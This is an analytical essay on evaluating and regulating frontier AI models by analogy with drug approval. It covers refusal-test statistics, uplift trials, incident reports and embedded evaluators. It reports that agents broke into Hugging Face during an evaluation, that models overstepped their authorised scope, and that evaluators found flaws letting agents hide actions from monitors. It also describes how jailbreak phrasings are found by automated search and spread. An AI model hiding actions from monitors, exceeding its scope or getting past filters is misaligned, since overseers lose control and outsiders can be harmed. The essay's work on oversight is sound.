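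If none of 3,000 patients suffers a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, as many as 1,000 could suffer it without contradicting the trial. In Study 301, 898 people took lecanemab, so a side effect that none of them had could still affect up to about 1 in 300 people. This is one reason drug regulators keep collecting data after approval.

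Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The bound on its failure rate is again 1 in 1,000. If the public sends a million such requests a day, the test is consistent with up to 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to lower that bound to one a day, and about 1.1 billion to lower it to one a year.

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. A dangerous answer also doesn't necessarily lead to an attack, since most people who receive one will do nothing with it. But the limits hold only if the tests are independent of each other and resemble what happens later. Both assumptions are reasonable for patients but poor for models.

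A developer can break the first assumption by accident. If the 3,000 tests consist of 30 prompts, each repeated 100 times, and the outcome depends mostly on the prompt, the developer has effectively run closer to 30 tests. The bound is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Attackers break both assumptions on purpose. Suppose that one phrasing in ten million gets past a model's filter. If a million people a day each tried one phrasing at random, one of them would succeed about every ten days. An attacker can instead have software try variations until one works, then reuse it. Once the attacker posts it online, thousands of people could succeed on the same afternoon. Drug side effects don't spread like this, because one patient's reaction doesn't make another's more likely. Carpenter and Ezell count the possibility that AI risks can spread among the main reasons that drug-style approval may fit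 AI badly.

A regulator would learn more about a model's safeguards from the effort needed to break them than from the share of requests the model refused. A developer could report how many hours skilled testers spent before they broke the filter, what tools they had and what they were paid for succeeding. Unlike a refusal rate, these figures would show how well the filter held up against people trying to find its weak point.

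### A trial with 153 novices

The nearest equivalent to a clinical trial is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Most have involved planning or answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares human studies since 2023, lists two earlier trials in a physical laboratory, one with eight participants and the other with ten.

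*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in how to use the equipment or which materials to choose.

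Three of the five tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial formed the core sequence for producing a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making virus particles. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. The trial had many of the protections of a drug trial. They registered the main outcome before it started, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. They registered the analysis plan only after the trial had begun and lowered the pass mark for virus production after it ended, but they did both before anyone working on the analysis learned who had used AI.

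Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A higher share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned its size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. With the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a later analysis, which estimated that a person with AI was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced success a little, increased it a lot or made no difference. The researchers chose this analysis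 after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison.

The trial is good evidence against a large effect on novices, at least for the models of the time. The AI group could use OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, among others, all without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, yet more than nine in ten of the group still failed to complete the sequence. The result also gives later trials a baseline, since experts had disagreed about how many novices would succeed without AI.

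The study can't show what a trained biologist or a well-funded team could do with the same models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Many in the AI group made limited use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

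The models are the most obvious limit. The trial ended in August 2025, and more capable ones have replaced all of those it used.

#### A large effect on screen, a small one in the laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for novices working on computers. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices using AI beat the experts.

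A developer with only the computer results would probably have expected far more success in the laboratory. Specialists did too. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, forecast completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The studies used different people and tasks, so nobody can use them to calculate how much laboratory success a given benchmark score predicts. But together they show that a surrogate can change a lot while results at the next step towards harm barely change.

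METR's post proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months and checking the benchmarks against the results. Medicine validates surrogates in a similar way, and the approach could work for the link between benchmark scores and laboratory skill. One trial gives only one data point, but several trials with different models would show whether higher scores go with more success. The cost seems manageable, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and LAB-Bench, a widely used biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. The larger obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, since the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year.

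The post accepts that most models would reach the public before their trial finished, because a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

Trials with 2026 models have so far involved only written work. Anthropic included two in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices, each using a single model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The report's rubric covered 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Participants using Beam, Reflection's own model, scored 0.4 on average, and those using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 6.6.

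| Study | Models | Task | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Biology questions and exercises on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% with the internet alone |
| Reflection | 2026 | Five hours of planning | 0.4 with Beam, against 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

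Reflection didn't test any of the plans in a laboratory, so Kimi K3's higher score shows only that the model helped people write better plans. The company says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Nobody appears to have published a physical-laboratory trial with 2026 models, although *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers and governments increasingly cite uplift trials in important decisions.

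Even a perfect laboratory trial would leave people to judge how much its result changes the risk of an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would associate that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This may be the best estimate available, but nobody can test it, and specialists had been badly wrong about the one step that researchers could check.

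### Incidents as evidence

Outcomes have arguably started to arrive. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which showed without a benchmark that models could attack a real company. Developers already treat such events as evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations.

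This reply is right about what models can do, because a single real break-in is better evidence of an ability than any number of simulated ones. But incidents are much less useful for estimating how often harm occurs or for comparing one model with another.

A model with more reported incidents can still be the safer one. Suppose that the developer of Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections, reports 12 incidents in a year, and a rival reports three. If Alder carried out 60 million tasks and the rival's model five million, the reported rates are 0.2 and 0.6 per million tasks. If Alder's developer also detects 80% of its incidents and the rival detects only 20%, the true rates are 0.25 and 3 per million, so the rival's model is 12 times as likely to cause an incident on a given task.

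Drug regulators have similar trouble with voluntary reports of side effects, which many doctors never send. But they can often use prescriptions or insurance claims to estimate how many people took the drug, and they can order a registry that follows every enrolled patient, as the FDA did for lecanemab. AI developers know how many tasks their models carry out, but a regulator may receive incident reports without that figure. Nobody has the figure for a model that people run on their own computers.

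Known incidents are also a biased sample. A developer with good monitoring finds more failures, and may look worse than one that doesn't search. A break-in at a company with alert security staff becomes public, while an unnoticed theft may not. If someone used a model to plan an attack and then gave up, the only record might be a conversation that nobody has read. Carpenter and Ezell expect standard ways of reporting AI incidents to take considerable time and money to develop, as those for drugs did.

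Investigators may then disagree about the cause. An agent that attacks an outside computer may have misread its instructions, or its developer may have set up the test badly. If a poisoner consulted a chatbot, a prosecutor might call its help essential, and the developer might reply that a library book contained the same information. To settle this, investigators would need to know what the poisoner would have done without the model, and an uplift trial can estimate that only for an average participant.

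Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over doctors. A doctor who suspects a drug is harming a patient can stop it and see whether the patient recovers, but giving it again to confirm may be dangerous. Investigators can rerun the same model in a sealed copy of the original environment hundreds of times, changing the instructions or safeguards to see what makes a difference. They can do this only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model and a full record of the incident.

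Better incident data would help most with harms that are fairly common and not too severe, such as minor break-ins or fraud. It would help less with catastrophes, because a regulator can't wait for enough of them to calculate a rate. Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point about learning gradually from experience, arguing that the worst harms may create conditions that are hard to escape.

### Who benefits and who bears the risk

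Even with good estimates of harm and benefit, a regulator would still need a rule for weighing them, and the drug rule doesn't transfer easily. Drug regulators approve a medicine when its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. A person who takes lecanemab might keep more of their memory but might also suffer a brain bleed, and can discuss both with a doctor before deciding. The EU could exclude people with two copies of the ApoE ε4 variant because they were themselves at higher risk.

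Some drugs also put people other than the patient at risk. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect others, and the FDA has to consider that someone else may take a prescribed opioid. But decisions about drugs are still mainly about the patient.

A frontier model's customer gets help with work or research, but a person killed in an attack may never have used the model, and the customer can't accept the risk on that person's behalf. Some benefits also go to people who never use the model, for instance when it helps a hospital defend its network or a laboratory find a new drug, so a refusal can harm them too.

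A regulator could deal with this by adding up the expected effects on everyone. Suppose a model would save 500 lives a year through better medical research but might contribute to an attack that kills a million people. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100,000 per year, the expected loss is ten lives a year and the regulator should approve the model. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year and it should refuse. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the result depends mostly on which one the regulator assumes. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the harshest restrictions merely because somebody can imagine a terrible result.

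Another approach is to limit the risk to outsiders, however large the benefit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, but sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom an industry imposes a risk. This principle suits AI better than the drug rule does because it gives more protection to people who haven't agreed to the danger, but it also requires an estimate of the probability of harm.

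Reflection avoided the need for one by asking whether Beam would add to the danger from models that people could already get. That is a sensible question, and a small trial can help answer it because it requires only a comparison. But the answer depends on what other developers have already released. Once one company has published the weights of a dangerous model, every later model that is no more dangerous can pass. Before the first such model came out, a regulator using this rule would have to decide how much danger is acceptable, because it would have no earlier model for comparison.

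## Who writes the public summary and what it contains

Whoever decides how much risk is acceptable usually has to explain the decision to people who can't read the full file. Regulators wrote that explanation when they approved lecanemab. For a frontier model, the developer normally writes it, although outside evaluators have begun to publish their own accounts.

| Document | Author | What the author has seen | What the author wants |
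|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review or EMA assessment report | Regulator | The whole dossier | To defend its decision |
| System card | Developer | Everything the company knows | To sell the model and seem careful |
| Summary of an EU Model Report | Developer | Everything the company knows | The same, and to satisfy the AI Office |
| External evaluation | Evaluator | Whatever the developer agreed to show | To be credible and keep its access |

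The developer knows more about its model than anyone else in the table, so its summary could be the best of the four. But readers have reason to doubt it because the developer profits from the release.

### What the EU Code makes developers publish

Under Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a developer publishes a summary of its Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the Code's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The EMA must publish its assessment of a drug with no such condition.

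The developer makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, and Measure 10.2 leaves room for disagreement about this. The developer could argue that publishing a summary adds nothing because the AI Office already has the full report. A critic could reply that publication nearly always helps to assess a risk, because outside researchers often notice what officials miss.

If the developer publishes a summary, it must include high-level descriptions of its risk assessment results and safeguards. A page or two might be enough. The developer can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's SB 53, the measure doesn't require the developer to describe or justify what it removed. The duty also covers updates, so the developer should revise a published summary when the Model Report changes.

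The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, which readers of a system card can't do. But the Code sets duties for developers and doesn't require the AI Office to write its own summary. If officials think a developer's summary is too favorable, they can press the developer privately, and the public may never hear about it.

### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card and AISI's test gave opposite impressions of whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol was better at staying within its authorised scope. Neither organisation had to account for the other's result.

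A drug regulator's summary review would have discussed both results and ended with a decision. For Astra, it might have concluded that the model oversteps less often than Sol in everyday coding but more often in tempting security work, so OpenAI must keep its classifiers on for security customers. No public authority was responsible for writing such a review, so readers had to find both documents and work out why their results differed.

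An outside evaluator also has to explain which evidence it saw, because one evaluator may have seen far more than another. A drug regulator can usually leave this out, since readers of an FDA review know that the agency had the dossier. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR lists the nonpublic evidence carried over from its previous review, including a draft of an internal review, and tries to mark each place where that evidence influenced its conclusions.

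### Why the author matters

The case for having a regulator write the summary is that it has seen the whole file and doesn't sell the product. This makes it harder for the company to mislead the regulator by choosing what to show, and the regulator lacks an obvious motive to mislead readers. AI developers write their system cards with full access, but they have a large interest in selling the product. Most journalists don't have that interest, but they have little access.

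Even honest staff at the developer may interpret an ambiguous result generously after working on a model for a year. OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using outside assessors.

#### Regulators' own interests

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, another antibody against amyloid, after its outside advisers had voted by a large majority that the evidence of benefit was inadequate. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. The FDA had no product to sell, but it was under strong pressure to offer patients a treatment, and drug companies' fees fund much of its reviewing.

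Outsiders could still see the problem because the FDA published the review in which its own statisticians had rejected the evidence. Publishing separate, signed reviews protected readers better than the agency's lack of a commercial interest did. An AI regulator would need to do the same, and the need might be greater if its government also bought models for the armed forces or saw the developer as a national champion.

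#### Evaluators' dependence on developers

Under the Code, contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies should help keep an external evaluator independent. Avoiding financial dependence is the easier part of independence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured around $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months.

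Other evaluators have closer ties to developers. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate its models through Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's announcement called pooled or government funding better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

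An evaluator funded by donations still needs the developer to give it access. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may invite them when it expects a favourable report. Suppose it has six safety systems and invites evaluators to examine the three it is proudest of. All three reports could be favourable and accurate and still give readers a poor idea of the other three systems.

#### When there is no decision to explain

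The FDA writes its reviews because it has to approve or refuse a drug. An authority that only receives notifications may have no comparable decision to explain, even if it reads them in full.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The imperfection matters for the public because American bank examiners' reports are confidential, so inspectors can have excellent access and still leave the public with almost nothing to read. The Federal Reserve, for example, released its supervisors' material on Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed in March 2023.

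A lawsuit also gives officials a reason to write. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". It is striking that this claim came from a prosecutor instead of a safety report. But a complaint presents only one side and comes after something has gone wrong. It would be better to require the authority to publish its assessment on fixed dates, whether or not it has decided anything.

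### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of employees who assess the same risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such assessment, which took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

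Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. Stating only that the review took place may be worse than disclosing nothing, because the developer can advertise the review while nobody outside knows what it found.

They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Each would cover the scope of the work, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. The developer would see the report before publication and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would control the text and tell readers whether any removal mattered to the conclusions. The developer would then publish its plan for responding.

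Current arrangements vary in how closely they match this. METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, examined OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026 and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

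#### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies were privately seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

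Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". This closely resembles the split between dossier and summary, with METR in the regulator's place but unable to refuse release.

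NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and the most access. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

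SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. It therefore has the weakest right to publish, on the subject that outsiders can check least. Anthropic is right to worry, because a careless sentence about biology could do real harm, and it has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review. But a general right of approval also lets a company block a conclusion it dislikes. A list of subjects the company may remove, with an outside biologist to settle disputes, would address the hazard more precisely.

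OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo considered it essential that the agreement gave it the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

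| Arrangement | Who controls the report | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can tell readers about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | METR | Narrow categories set in advance | That it thinks a removal is unjustified |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication | No narrow limit reported | No such right reported |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | The evaluators, for a broad summary only | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
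| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence | How removals affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

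The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it is more troubling because Apollo can't choose whom to interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI selects the staff who speak to Apollo and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews.

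Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz also thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes it because credible groups are doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to accept.

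Both of his points seem right. Apollo's freedom to describe its limits will help readers decide how much weight to give its conclusions, but it won't tell them what Apollo would have found with better access. The four assessors also have different jobs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work, so its publications will be a poor substitute for an independent summary.

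Developers also want time to respond before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix findings among OpenAI's principles for assessors. The request is reasonable for vulnerabilities, since security researchers commonly give software makers about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing its details. It makes less sense for a finding that a test was badly designed, because attackers can't exploit that information. Any delay also needs a final date, or the developer can postpone bad news until the model has left the market.

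Expectations of these reports have risen quickly. In 2025, METR let OpenAI review METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. Sato, the METR researcher who listed the redactions, said they did not affect METR's conclusions and considered the review reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". Readers who are asked to rely on a report in place of a regulator's review need stronger terms than METR's.

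### A specimen summary

The table below is an invented example of a summary that a regulator might write from the full file. It covers the biological evaluation of Alder, the imaginary model that scored higher than human experts on average but did badly on one of the four stages.

| Line | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Author | The regulator. The developer had ten working days to correct factual errors. |
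| Model and harness | Alder, June version, with browsing and the doubled computing budget, in the developer's strongest harness. Filter off. |
| Date and expiry | Tested in July. Expires in January, or earlier if dangerous answers get past the filter in more than 1% of attempts, or if a public harness raises any stage score above a limit held by the regulator. |
| Testers and access | The developer ran all 40 tasks. An evaluator chosen by the regulator repeated 20 of them over four weeks and read every transcript. |
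| Result against threshold | Alder averaged 62%, with a margin of error of 4 points. Twelve virologists averaged 55%. In May the developer had promised more safeguards if Alder beat the experts, and it has added them. |
| Removed | For public safety: 39 tasks, all prompts and transcripts, and the scores by stage. For commercial reasons: how the developer trained the filter. |
| Who checked the removals | An independent panel read all the removed text. It accepted these removals and made the developer restore one other passage. It considers the stage scores material to the conclusion. |
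| Disagreement | The evaluator finds the average too reassuring, because Alder is much stronger on some stages than on others and an expert could use it only where it is strong. The developer disagrees. The regulator agrees with the evaluator and has required a stricter filter. |

Each line has a price for the developer:

| Line | What it costs the developer | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
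| Author | Control of the wording | Whether the person judging the model also sells it |
| Model and harness | The chance to apply an old result to a new version | Whether the version in use is the one that was tested |
| Date and expiry | A new test by January | Whether the result is still current |
| Testers and access | Staff time, possibly close to a launch | How much of the test an outsider repeated |
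| Result against threshold | Bad publicity, and the freedom to move the threshold later | Whether the developer kept its promise |
| Removed | A stated reason for every removal | How much is missing, and on which ground |
| Who checked the removals | More people who know its secrets | Whether anyone independent read the missing text |
| Disagreement | Publication of criticism it considers wrong | Which conclusion is in doubt, and why |

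The disagreement line is probably the part of the summary most damaging to the developer and most useful to the reader. Without the scores by stage, an average of 62% against 55% looks like a modest lead, although Alder could nearly triple an expert's chance of completing the attack. The evaluator can use the line to warn readers that the average leaves out something important, without identifying the stages.

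The expiry line is worded as it is for a similar reason. A public condition that named stage D would reveal Alder's weakest point, so the regulator keeps the exact limit confidential and says publicly only that one exists. Readers can't tell when Alder has crossed that limit, but they can check the January date and ask the regulator whether anything has changed.

Because most of the tasks stay secret, readers still have to rely on the evaluator and the panel. It would help to name the panel's members and their employers, and to list earlier cases in which they overruled a developer. A panel that has never restored a passage may have worked only with careful developers, or it may approve whatever it receives.

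One page also can't replace the longer documents, because specialists need the detail in them to find mistakes. The regulator should publish the specimen as a cover sheet for the evaluator's report and the developer's system card. If the developer and the regulator still disagree about a fact after the ten days, the cover sheet should give both versions, so that the developer can't use its right to correct errors to delay publication.
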